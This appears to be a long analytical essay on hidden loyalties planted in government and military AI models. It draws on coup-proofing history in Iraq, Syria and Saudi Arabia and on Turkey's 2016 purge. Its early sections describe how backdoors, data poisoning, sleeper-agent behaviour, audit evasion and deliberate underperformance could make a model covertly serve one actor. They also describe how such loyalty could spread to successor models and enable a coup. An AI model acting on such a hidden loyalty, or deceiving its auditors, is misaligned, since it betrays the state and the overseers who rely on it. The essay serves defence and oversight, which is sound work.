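# Checking Government and Military AI for Hidden Loyalties

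## Hidden loyalties in government and military AI: what they are and how they could arise

An AI model has a hidden loyalty when someone has deliberately given it a tendency to advance a particular actor's interests and has not disclosed this. The actor might be the company that built the model, one of its executives, a government official, a political faction or a foreign state. Research papers mostly use the term "secret loyalty" and call the actor the "principal". "Hidden beneficiary" is a clearer name for the actor, because in the theory of civilian control over armies "principal" means the legitimate superior.

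The problem is most serious in a state's security chain, meaning the people and systems through which it gathers intelligence, gives orders and uses force. States have long worried that a general, a clerk or an equipment supplier secretly serves somebody else, and have built institutions to guard against it. AI models now do some of these people's work. It is unclear which of the older checks still work on a model and what a state would have to add.

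### What counts as a hidden loyalty

A tendency in a model is a hidden loyalty only if someone intended it, the people who operate or oversee the model do not know about it, and it favours an identifiable actor. If any of these conditions is missing, the problem is different and usually needs a different remedy.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of tampering with AI systems, uses the term "systematic ideological bias" for cases such as a model that praises one party whenever politics comes up. It ranks this as the least worrying way to subvert a model because ordinary tests reveal it fairly easily. Similarly, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), an ICML paper, notes that regulators, customers and the public can see and push back against loyalties that a developer writes into its published rules for a model. The distinction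 between open and hidden loyalties isn't always clear, because a developer can plant a slant for a party's benefit without disclosing it, leaving others able to see the slant but not its purpose.

A usage limit is much easier to distinguish from a hidden loyalty when the supplier states it openly, because the customer can read it and turn down the contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted contract terms to keep the US military from using the models for certain kinds of mass surveillance of citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon refused and insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes".

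Backdoors are harder to distinguish from hidden loyalties. A backdoor is a planted behaviour triggered by a fixed signal that the attacker chose. In 2025 a security researcher who goes by Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get past the finished model's safety rules. Banerjee and Aarne cite this as proof that tampering already happens outside the laboratory. But the flaw favoured nobody in particular, since any user who knew the trick could use it.

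Researchers disagree about whether a backdoor that favours someone counts as a hidden loyalty. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study from the research organisation Forethought, reserve the term for systems that work flexibly and reliably for their real controller, and exclude models with a few pre-selected odd behaviours. Banerjee and Aarne likewise describe a loyalty that needs no specific trigger. Kwon and colleagues include the narrower cases. The wider definition is probably better for a ministry, which is betrayed either way, but whether anyone has yet built an AI with a hidden loyalty depends on the definition.

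Training can also accidentally produce a model that pursues a goal its developers never wanted and conceals it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* distinguishes whether someone inserted the motive from whether the motive is loyalty to somebody, two questions that people tend to conflate. An extremist could plant an ideology that has no beneficiary. A badly designed reward could make a model loyal to its developer's chief executive even though nobody asked for that. Something similar may explain why xAI's Grok looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions.

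A deliberately planted loyalty is easier to defend against than an accidental one in some ways and harder in others. A plotter has to alter data, code, an instruction, or the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), and may leave traces in logs and file histories. Penalties can deter plotters, who risk losing their careers and their freedom. Auditors can also test for loyalty to each likely beneficiary by name, because there are only so many people to whom anyone would bother to make a model loyal. But a plotter who knows how the auditors work can keep adjusting the model until it passes, a risk that training accidents don't pose.

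A conspirator also has to give the model the exact loyalty they intend. If developers generally find it hard to give a model exactly the goals they want, a conspirator will too. But a failed attempt can still leave the model with some other hidden aim that neither the state nor the conspirator chose.

### How broadly it activates, and how freely the model acts

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises two scales that Kwon and colleagues use to classify loyalties. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty shows itself. It runs from a single trigger defined by the attacker, such as an exact phrase, to cases where the model continually assesses whether the beneficiary has something at stake. Action space breadth is the range of actions the model might take for the beneficiary, from a single act that the attacker specified in advance to whatever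 the model judges will help.

In a security setting the four corners might look like this:

| | One act, specified in advance | Acts the model selects by its own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed signal | An autonomous weapon refuses to engage any target that displays a certain visual marker. | A planning assistant works normally until an agreed phrase appears, and from then on bends its advice to help the officer who supplied the phrase. |
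| The model's reading of the context | A coding agent adds the same weakness whenever the surrounding files suggest that the software is for a military network. | An intelligence assistant weighs every task for its bearing on one faction, tones down a warning in one report and leaves a name out of another. |

The example of the weapon that spares marked targets comes from Banerjee and Aarne. The other examples illustrate the scheme, and none describes a known case.

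A loyalty triggered by an exact phrase will probably never show up in testing, because testers are unlikely to try that phrase. But someone has to get the phrase to the right machine at the right moment. A loyalty that depends on context doesn't need anyone to send a trigger, and it can respond to events its installer never foresaw. However, it could be exposed on many more occasions, and it demands a lot of the model, which has to work out what the beneficiary wants, keep up when those wishes change, and tell the beneficiary's real messages from fakes. The essay on schemer motivations suggests that defenders could exploit that last requirement by impersonating the beneficiary and watching what the model does.

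### Where the models already work

More than half of the US Defense Department's workforce has used GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI models that opened in December 2025. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and about half a million were using generative AI more or less daily, according to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). Officials' counts differ somewhat, and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher one only days later. At the start of the second Trump administration, roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI. The portal offers Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, and staff have used it to build some 100,000 agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of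 steps by itself. Commercial models already run on some classified systems, and Mazol said the department would extend them across its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programs.

Much of this is desk work. Pentagon officials have talked about using AI to generate reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). In October 2026 the department began a pilot in which AI helps manage classification and the handling of sensitive military information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). One official told Vincent about turning away any staff product that had not been through AI at least once. Congress relies on those reports to oversee the military, and classification determines who may know what, so a disloyal model doing either job would interfere with checks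 on military power.

The Maven Smart System is closer to the use of force. Palantir's platform combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). His office says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all of its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). ChatGPT and Grok have replaced Anthropic's model for Maven's military users.

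Civilian agencies also use AI heavily. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Ernst & Young survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, and they count software development among the government uses that adversaries would most like to corrupt. Flaws in code written by a model can end up in systems that contain no AI. Their report opens with a hypothetical case set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence corrupts a popular coding agent and its developer takes nine months to notice. By then nobody can tell safe code from compromised code, and government and industry have to rewrite years of software.

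Some of the current deployment is shallower than the user counts suggest. Another official told Vincent that GenAI.mil could not access the official's inbox and had no interface for other programs. The official also said that work that took 20 minutes with a commercial model at home took four hours on government systems. Where that is still true, a model produces text and a person has to act on it. Outsiders may find it harder to track how quickly this changes. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 on President Trump's order, and that experts urged it to publish the kind of information its predecessor used to supply.

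### Where a loyalty could enter, and who could put it there

A model goes through several stages before it reaches a government desk, and different people can get at each of them.

The first is the training data. Developers collect enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public internet, so complete outsiders can influence this stage. The size of the dataset offers less protection than one would expect. Researchers at Anthropic found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne use this result to argue that malicious documents become harder to find as datasets grow. The experiment concerned backdoors, however, and it would be harder to use public data alone to plant a loyalty that adapts to circumstances.

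Later training uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material to shape how the model behaves. To tamper with it, an outsider would need stolen credentials or a recruit inside the company, while an employee on the right team already has access. Government versions may go through another round of training, because the models on GenAI.mil are tuned for government use. Whoever does that tuning could also plant a hidden loyalty.

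Standing instructions are text that accompanies every request and tells the model how to behave, so adding a hidden loyalty through them requires no training. The developer, the contractor that builds the surrounding product, or the agency that runs it can write them, which means that officials could also introduce a loyalty this way. Instructions are the easiest stage to inspect, provided that someone outside the small group that writes them is allowed to read them.

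Updates could also introduce a hidden loyalty. Suppliers replace their models often, and each new model goes through the earlier stages again after the customer has finished vetting the previous one. Certifying one version therefore gives only limited assurance about later versions.

Banerjee and Aarne list nation-states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents among the actors who might give an AI a hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues rank the leaders of AI companies first. These executives have wide authority over their staff and can demand unmonitored access to the strongest models, citing productivity or legal risk. A government official is a more plausible culprit where the state controls AI development so closely that the official is in effect running the project. Davidson and colleagues also think major rival states will probably have some insiders in each other's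 top AI projects, and a few insiders could do a lot with a large hacking and research effort behind them. Davidson and colleagues' ranking is awkward for governments that buy AI, because the executives ranked first also vouch for the product.

### Forethought's argument

Davidson and colleagues describe how all this could lead to a seizure of power. They start from the premise that even dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. Both have refused often enough that anyone planning a coup must first win them over. AI that outperforms top human experts, and robots that can replace soldiers, would remove that need. They were writing in April 2025 about systems far more advanced than those of the time, and they identified three dangers from them.

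Developers can make an AI system loyal to a person without hiding it. In one scenario, a military buys robots to replace soldiers while tension with a rival is rising. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which prevails in a conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some situations. This problem is foreseeable, but the robots are deployed anyway because of the pressure to move quickly.

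Even if a society rules out open loyalties in its AI, hidden ones remain a danger. A third danger, exclusive access, does not require AI inside the army. A few people might control abilities in weapons design, hacking and strategy that nobody else has. This could happen because rising costs have left fewer leading developers, because a government has merged them into one project, or because executives keep the best models to themselves.

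Each of these dangers can make the others worse. If the AI systems doing a company's research openly take orders from one executive, that executive can tell them to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, with no human colleague there to object. If the company is also far ahead of everyone else, outside auditors will have to examine its models with weaker tools than the company used to make them. A secretly loyal model could even underperform on purpose for everyone except its beneficiary, who would then have exclusive access to its full capabilities.

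A hidden loyalty could spread from a company's internal models to military systems through AI research. Suppose a developer's models write the training code, choose the data and check the results. If those models are secretly loyal to someone, they can pass the loyalty to the models they help build, which can pass it on again, until a later model is deployed in a defence ministry. The loyalty is hardest to insert the first time, because uncompromised models or people may notice and resist. After that, the compromised models can help insert it into their successors.

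The argument has two weak points, both about detection. Davidson and colleagues accept that people could still catch the transfer if they kept overseeing development, and that detection methods will improve along with concealment methods. The chance of catching the transfer therefore depends heavily on whether companies maintain human oversight once it slows them down, and on whether auditors can inspect the training data and the model's internals.

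Backdoors already exist, and so do experimental "sleeper agents", models that conceal a trained behaviour until certain conditions are met. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained narrow loyalties into models of three sizes, and auditors who could test only inputs and outputs mostly missed them. A year earlier, Davidson and colleagues had thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent AI system a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing. The experiment does not really contradict them, because it shows that the training works but did not test whether someone could hide that training from a large company's staff, reviews and logs.

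The other steps are forecasts. Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that models still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on an attacker's behalf without a trigger, though they thought this could change soon. Nobody has shown a loyalty passing from one generation of models to the next in the way Forethought describes, but the precondition is getting closer because the leading developers are all trying to automate their own research. A coup by secretly loyal military robots is the most distant step, since all the others would have to happen first. No one has publicly documented a deliberate hidden loyalty in a model that a government was using.

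### Why copying matters

If training gives a model a hidden loyalty, every copy of that model has it. A disloyal officer who wants to do more than one post allows has to recruit others, and any of them may report the approach. Copies of a model don't need to recruit each other or meet, so they may never leave the traces that expose a human conspiracy. Davidson and colleagues note that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems, and that assistants with different tuning and instructions may still be built on the same underlying model.

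Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September 2026 that the department had made a mistake in being "solely reliant on one model". A hidden loyalty in that model could have reached every office that depended on it. GenAI.mil now divides its 1.7 million users among three suppliers, but an even split would still leave each with well over half a million. Those users do not yet take orders from a machine, and most of them presumably read what they sign, but a disloyal model could influence more drafts than any disloyal general ever has.

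Copying helps the defender too. Testers can question a model ten thousand times and erase its memory after each attempt, which counter-intelligence officers cannot do with a human suspect, and a loyalty found in one copy is in all the others. Removing the loyalty takes longer. About six months after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, Michael said the move of classified work to other models was roughly 90% complete, even though the department knew exactly which model it wanted to remove.

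## Rival armed forces as protection against coups

A ruler with only one army has nothing to fall back on if that army turns disloyal, and a ministry with only one AI model is in a similar position. The ruler's usual fear is a coup, which Powell and Thyne (2011) define as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* counts 491 coup attempts worldwide since 1950, about half of them successful.

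Coup-proofing is what rulers do to prevent coups. The most studied form is counterbalancing, which means keeping armed forces outside the regular military's command that could resist the military, such as a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a party militia. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist who has compiled data on these forces, explained in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* that they report to the regime separately from the regular military and have access to the places plotters would need to seize. A ruler can use counterbalancing without knowing which officers are disloyal, so it is worth studying for AI models, whose loyalties may be just as hard to see.

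### Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria

In *Coup-Proofing*, the RAND analyst James Quinlivan (1999) examined how three Middle Eastern regimes had stayed in power despite the region's history of coups. Arab states went through 55 coup attempts between 1949 and 1980, and about half succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Assad came to power in the last of them and was still president when Quinlivan wrote. Saddam Hussein was also still president of Iraq, despite a crushing military defeat.

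Quinlivan found five elements in all three countries. The rulers gave the most sensitive posts to relatives, fellow tribesmen or members of their own sect. They built a second military alongside the regular one. They set up several security agencies with overlapping duties, which watched the army and one another and reported separately to the leadership. They gave regular officers good technical training, and they funded all of these measures.

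Trusted people alone could not fill an army. The Alawites, Assad's religious minority, made up about 12% of Syria's population. Men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4% of the population, so even if every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, they would have numbered only 13.7 per 1,000 Syrians. That is far more than the roughly two police officers per 1,000 people in the United States, but fewer than the 20 per 1,000 that a conflict like Northern Ireland's can require. Armies need even more people. To supply the 10,000 lower-ranking troops of one division, a community would need more than 70,000 members, and every man in that age group would have to serve. Saddam Hussein's tribe was about 0.1% of Iraq's population.

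Rulers who want a large army therefore have to arm people they do not fully trust, and they use the parallel military to make this less dangerous. It can be much smaller than the army because it does not have to win a civil war, but it must be loyal, close to the capital, outside the defence ministry's chain of command, and armed heavily enough that army officers take it seriously. Saudi Arabia relied partly on geography, stationing the regular army in distant military cities near the borders and large National Guard units between the army and the capital. The Guard recruits from tribes that stood by the kingdom's founder during a revolt in 1929.

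Quinlivan argues that a ruler who fears his officers can still benefit from training them well, because competent officers will not attempt a coup until they have enough troops to defeat the parallel military. They therefore have to bring more units into the plot, which means more messages and more people who might give it away.

### How Iraq built up its layers

The Baath Party took power in Iraq in 1968, purged the army and gave the vacant posts to its own members. Saddam Hussein used party files that recorded each member's tribal ties to place people he trusted in key positions and move those he doubted to marginal ones.

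At first Nazim Kzar was the regime's only security chief. In June 1973 he attempted a coup and almost succeeded, although he had organised it badly and had little political support. The regime responded by creating more security agencies. One of them, the Military Security Service, had about 5,000 people, enough to place agents in every formation and at every level of the army. Members of the agencies also had reason to stay loyal, because they had taken part in so much repression that they could not expect to survive a change of regime. When Kurdish rebels captured a prison held by 300 secret policemen and guards, they killed all the defenders.

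The Republican Guard was the main parallel military. In 1980 it was little more than a large brigade, and many of its men came from Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home town. Saddam kept it out of the first attack on Iran. When the army could not clear the Iranian city of Khorramshahr, he committed the brigade but sent one of its units back to protect Baghdad. By 1987 the leadership feared that it might lose the war, and expanded the Guard from about seven brigades to 28 to go on the offensive. Tikrit could not supply that many men, so the Guard took competent soldiers from the regular army and drafted college students. It became Iraq's main offensive force.

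The larger Guard was more useful in war, but Saddam Hussein could no longer count on personal ties to keep it loyal. After the Gulf War of 1991 he formed a Special Republican Guard from its most reliable members, partly to protect the regime from the rest of the Guard. By the late 1990s the main layers looked like this:

| Force | Size | Part in preventing a coup |
|---|---|---|
| Regular army | 18 divisions | The force most likely to attempt one, so the regime kept most of it near the borders and invasion routes |
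| Republican Guard | 6 divisions | Could block the army's way to the capital |
| Special Republican Guard | 4 brigades | Protected the leadership from everyone else, including the Republican Guard |
| Military Security Service | About 5,000 people | Watched the army from inside |

This system survived a severe test in 1991. Soldiers returning from the defeat in Kuwait rebelled around Basra, the revolt spread to within reach of Baghdad in six days, and the Kurds rose in the north, but Baghdad stayed quiet. The city held at least two Republican Guard brigades, which coalition aircraft had apparently not attacked, and the police had stayed at their posts. Quinlivan gives the security forces only part of the credit, because much of Baghdad's middle class depended on the government for its income and the regime was still handing out food.

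Iraq's Guard never revolted, but a similar force in Syria came close. Assad had created the Defense Companies to protect Damascus from the army and had put his brother Rifaat in charge of them. When Assad fell ill in late 1983, he began to suspect that Rifaat wanted to replace him. Rifaat's four brigades were the largest force in the capital. Assad brought in the Special Forces and part of an armoured division to reinforce Syria's Republican Guard, and the two sides confronted each other for about a month. The brothers settled the matter face to face, and Rifaat later went into exile.

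Rifaat could not be trusted with the capital, even though he was the president's brother. Assad could hold him off because he had several other forces under separate commanders. If Assad had built only the Defense Companies, he would have had to ask for help from the army they were meant to contain.

### Fewer successes, but no fewer attempts

All three of Quinlivan's regimes had survived, so his study cannot show how often the same methods fail. In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) made this criticism of many earlier studies, arguing that researchers who look only at rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in office cannot tell whether something else kept them there. *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin, 2021) presents her dataset of 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. She used more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, media stories and other sources to find out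 who supervised each force, who served in it, what weapons it had and where it was based.

De Bruin published her main results earlier, in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), an article based on the statistics and sixteen case studies. She found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. But those rulers do not face fewer attempts, and the odds of an attempt rise in the year after a ruler creates a new force.

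A ruler's yearly risk of losing office to a coup is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. The 491 attempts since 1950 took place over about 12,000 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year), so the average chance of an attempt is about 4% a year. Half of attempts succeed, so the risk of losing office is about 2%. If counterbalancing cut the success rate to 30%, an illustrative figure, the chance of an attempt would have to rise from 4% to nearly 7% before the ruler was worse off. A new force might well raise it that much for a year. But De Bruin found the increase in the year after the force's creation, so rulers who survive that year may keep the protection without the extra danger.

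The risk of a coup seems to depend on the kind of force a ruler creates. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book, new popular militias and new intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt in the following year. She found no significant link for presidential guards or militarised police. Her comparison of four countries partly fits this pattern. The rulers of Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and stayed in power, while the ruler of Mali created a popular militia and lost office. However, Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana created a presidential guard and also lost office. A statistical analysis can also miss a real effect when there are few cases of each type, so it would be rash to conclude that guards are safe.

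It is also uncertain whether new forces cause the extra attempts. De Bruin thinks they do, because soldiers resent a rival. But rulers have the strongest reason to create a new force when they sense that a coup is coming, and she acknowledges that her evidence cannot rule out this explanation. The cause is less in doubt for the finding about success rates. De Bruin found that an army's strength was only weakly related to whether its coups failed and to whether it faced counterweights, which makes it less likely that weak armies explain the link between the two.

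### Why the plotters lose

One of the two main explanations for why coups fail against divided forces is that plotters find it hard to coordinate, which Jonathan Powell stressed in his 2012 study of coup attempts and their outcomes. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster, in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*, likewise describe counterbalancing as dividing a country's soldiers among competing organisations so that they find it harder to act together. Commanders within one army meet regularly without arousing suspicion, but the heads of the army and the presidential guard have fewer excuses to talk, and each has to wonder whether the other would report the conversation.

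De Bruin puts more weight on resistance. Members of a presidential guard owe their good jobs to the ruler, and if the army takes over, it may disband the guard or cut their privileges. The plotters can promise not to, but the guards have little reason to believe them, since the old ruler might use the guard to regain power. So the guards are likely to fight. One reason to doubt that this reasoning applies to rival AI suppliers is that a second AI model has no career to lose.

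If counterbalancing mainly made plots hard to organise, there should be fewer coup attempts, because many plotters would give up or get caught before they moved. If it mainly gives some soldiers a reason to resist, attempts should continue but fail more often, which is the pattern De Bruin found. This finding isn't decisive, because counterbalancing could prevent some plots by making coordination harder while provoking others through resentment, leaving the total number of attempts about the same.

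In De Bruin's case studies of sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, resistance or the threat of it explained the outcomes much more often than poor coordination did. (The sixteen cases are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how often coups fail in general.) She discusses the experience of rulers including Daniel arap Moi of Kenya and Manuel Noriega of Panama. In 1982 Moi's government crushed an air force coup within a day and arrested close to 3,000 people, including the entire air force, according to UCDP's *Kenya*, an entry in a database of armed conflicts. In October 1989, rebel officers in Panama seized the military headquarters and forced Noriega out for a few hours. UCDP's *Panama* records that loyal troops then retook the building after heavy fighting.

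Noriega's rescuers had to decide to fight when the rebels already appeared to have won. Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* explains why that decision is so important. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Most soldiers care less about who governs than about avoiding a fight with their comrades and ending up on the winning side. They go along with a coup if they expect it to succeed and hold back if they expect it to fail, so the outcome they expect is the one that happens. Plotters therefore try to create the impression that they have already won, often by taking over a radio or television station. De Bruin notes that plotters who have coordinated well enough beforehand may be able to simply announce that they are in charge, without moving any troops.

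A simple calculation shows why members of a counterweight force can be harder to recruit into a coup than ordinary officers. Suppose an ordinary officer values being on the winning side at 1 and being on the losing side at 0, whether the coup succeeds or fails. The officer will join if the coup's chance of success seems better than one half. Now suppose a member of the presidential guard expects the plotters to disband the guard even if it helps them. Joining a successful coup is then worth only 0.2, while defeating the coup is still worth 1. If *p* is the chance that the coup succeeds, the guard member joins only when 0.2*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, so *p* must exceed five-sixths.

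These values are invented, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them. Army officers can work out that the guards will probably fight, so they lower their estimates of the coup's chances, and some who would have joined will wait instead. A fairly small force can therefore influence a much larger one without fighting, provided the larger one knows it is there and believes it will resist. This is presumably why Quinlivan insisted that a parallel military needs heavy weapons and must believe it can face the regular army.

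The ruler's whereabouts also affect what soldiers expect. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, studied 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that plotters who captured the leader were more likely to succeed. They were less likely to capture leaders who had a presidential guard independent of the army. Capture may help partly because a leader who is still free can go on the air and contradict the plotters' announcement. Noriega's return shows that a coup can fail even after the leader is captured if troops elsewhere are willing to fight.

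### What it costs

This protection weakens a ruler's army. Syria and Egypt both received several hundred new T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union shortly before their war with Israel in 1973. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave them to units that protected the regime or waited in reserve, so the divisions that opened its attack had older equipment. The Syrian Republican Guard joined the battle later as a single brigade alongside whole divisions, and it seems to have lost much of its T-62 force in an attack on the third day. Quinlivan argues that the individual units of a parallel military can be very good. They are hard to combine with the rest of the army, because the two have separate commanders who may hardly speak to each other. Iraq's chief of staff later said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

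De Bruin credits Caitlin Talmadge with showing that coup-proofing can undermine armies in battle, and Sheena Chestnut Greitens with showing that it can also harm civilians by giving security forces reasons to repress them. Greitens began this work in a dissertation on three anti-communist governments of the Cold War, *Coercive Institutions and State Violence under Authoritarianism* (Greitens, 2013).

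Rival armed forces make a coup attempt likely to fail by resisting it, but that resistance can also start a civil war. Most coup attempts don't lead to civil war, but De Bruin found that a rival force makes one more likely. She compares a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with one in 1965 that became a civil war. When there is only one armed force, a coup often ends quickly because nobody is in a position to fight back. A ruler may prefer a war to losing office even if the population does not.

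Counterbalancing can also leave a country exposed to rebels outside the army. Powell (2017) argues that the more rulers fear a coup, the less willing they are to send their best forces away from the capital, which leaves weaker forces to fight rebels in the provinces. The later history of Quinlivan's cases fits the idea that regimes well protected against coups can still be vulnerable in other ways. A US-led invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003, and rebels drove out Assad's son and successor, Bashar, in December 2024.

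### Scholars who doubt that it works

*The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, questions whether the region's rulers became as secure as they looked. Coups became less frequent over the period, which the study attributes to rulers breaking the cycle in which one coup led to another and staying in office longer. Officers were not necessarily less inclined to stage coups, and the danger to a ruler remained high even after many years in power. If the study is right, Quinlivan may have mistaken rulers' long survival for safety.

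Jerg Gutmann of the University of Hamburg, in a comment on De Bruin's book, wrote that his own research had left him "unimpressed with the ability of counterbalancing to prevent coups", which he regards as consistent with her findings. He wished she had compared her measure of counterbalancing with older ones to see where the results differ. This is a reasonable request, because researchers who simply count armed organisations will include some that are too far from the capital, or too lightly armed, to stop a coup. De Bruin identified potential counterweights by recording where forces were based and what equipment they had.

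Some of the disagreement arises because "coup" can mean any attempt or only a successful one. Powell cites Quinlivan's study, his own and De Bruin's as evidence that coup-proofing makes coups less likely, but De Bruin found this only for successful coups. Hamilton College's *De Bruin Presents on Coups and Civil War* (2015), an account of her early work, states that counterbalancing "frequently backfires" by provoking coups, but also that it significantly reduces their chances of success. The doubters have the stronger case on whether counterbalancing deters plotters, but there is good evidence that it helps to defeat them, although *The Myth of Coup-proofing* suggests that rulers who face repeated attempts may eventually lose.

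The popularity of counterbalancing is only weak evidence that it works, because rulers copy one another. Böhmelt and colleagues found, using data from 1976 to 2005, that governments follow the counterbalancing policies of other countries with a similar history of coups. These governments may be learning what works, but they may also be assuming that a policy works because many others use it.

Rulers are also vulnerable while they build a rival force, because the army can see it coming before it is strong enough to protect them. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators divide their forces despite the risk of retaliation, focusing on the period after a failed coup. The army may then be too weak to resist. But a state that waits until then to build a rival force won't have its protection during the coup itself.

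### Whom the rival forces protect

Counterbalancing helps whoever controls the rival forces, whether or not that person has any right to govern. The Republican Guard that stood by in Baghdad in 1991 protected a regime that had carried out extermination campaigns against the Kurds. Under civilian control, armed forces answer to the lawful political authority, but a guard that answers to one person can protect that person from the law as easily as from a military coup.

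De Bruin's book is about traditional military coups, mainly in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has. It does not cover self-coups, in which leaders already in office seize powers they are not entitled to or refuse to give up the ones they have. A president planning a self-coup would find a loyal guard extremely useful. If an army's AI were secretly loyal to the head of state, adding a second force with its own AI would not help as long as both forces reported to that leader.

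## Searching an army for a secret network: Turkey after the 2016 coup attempt

Counterbalancing lets a ruler survive without knowing which officers are disloyal. The alternative is to find and remove them. After a failed coup in July 2016, Turkey tried this on a huge scale, searching its army, police, courts and schools for members of a religious network it blamed for the coup. Investigators faced much the same difficulty as someone looking for a hidden loyalty in an AI model. Most suspects had done their jobs normally, so investigators had to rely on indirect signs.

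### The night of 15 July

The plotters, a group within the armed forces, called themselves the Peace at Home Council. *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), a European Court of Human Rights judgment on one of the many convictions that followed, describes the coup attempt. More than 8,000 military personnel took part. They bombed the parliament and the presidential compound, attacked the hotel where President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was staying, took the chief of the general staff hostage and blocked the Bosphorus bridges with tanks. By the government's count, they used about 70 aircraft and 246 armoured vehicles. More than 250 people died and more than 2,000 were injured.

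The plotters also took over the state broadcaster, where a newsreader announced, allegedly at gunpoint, that the council was in charge. But they had failed to capture Erdoğan, who appeared on another channel by video call and urged people to go out and resist. The coup had collapsed by morning. That day the authorities blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish cleric living in Pennsylvania.

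### What the state alleges, and what remains in dispute

Gülen's movement began in the 1960s as a religious community, and its followers went on to run schools, businesses, trade unions and media. According to Turkey's highest criminal court, the Court of Cassation, it was also a secret organisation with seven layers, and people in the first two gave it a respectable front without necessarily knowing its real aims. The state says members higher up had infiltrated the police, the courts and the armed forces.

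Erdoğan's party and the movement had once been allies. They fell out in December 2013, when corruption investigations implicated Erdoğan and people close to him, and he called the investigations a Gülenist conspiracy. From early 2014 Turkey's National Security Council described the movement in increasingly severe terms, first as a "structure threatening public peace" and then, in May 2016, seven weeks before the coup attempt, as a "terrorist organisation".

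Gülen denied any part in the coup attempt and suggested that the government might have staged it. He died in 2024, and the movement still denies involvement. The Foreign Affairs Committee of the British House of Commons concluded in 2017 that some individual Gülenists had taken part, but that the evidence about the movement's leaders was inconclusive. Nils Muižnieks, then the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, visited Turkey two months after the coup attempt. He noted that almost every Turkish citizen had had dealings with the movement, and that before the attempt Turkish society at large had seen no sign that it was ready to use violence.

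There is fairly good evidence that the movement had a hidden presence in the state. It is much less clear whether Gülen ordered the coup attempt, or how many of the plotters were his followers and how many had other motives. The European court did not settle either question.

### How investigators chose their suspects

The most important sign was ByLock, a free encrypted messaging app released on Google's app store in early 2014. Turkey's intelligence agency, the MİT, concluded that the app existed only for members of the movement and was made to look like an ordinary product. Users could not search for one another by name and had to exchange codes before talking, which the agency thought would suit an organisation divided into cells. Nobody advertised the app, and most of its users were in Turkey. The agency recovered about 17 million messages and classed about 15 million of them as movement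 business. The man named on the app's licence later told police he had realised in hindsight that a friend had developed it for the movement, but he was hoping for a lighter sentence in return for information.

Two Turkish forensic experts disputed the claim that only members of the movement could have used ByLock. They pointed out that anyone could download it and that well-known apps also delete messages automatically or require users to approve new contacts. They also thought the many messages unrelated to the movement were evidence against the claim.

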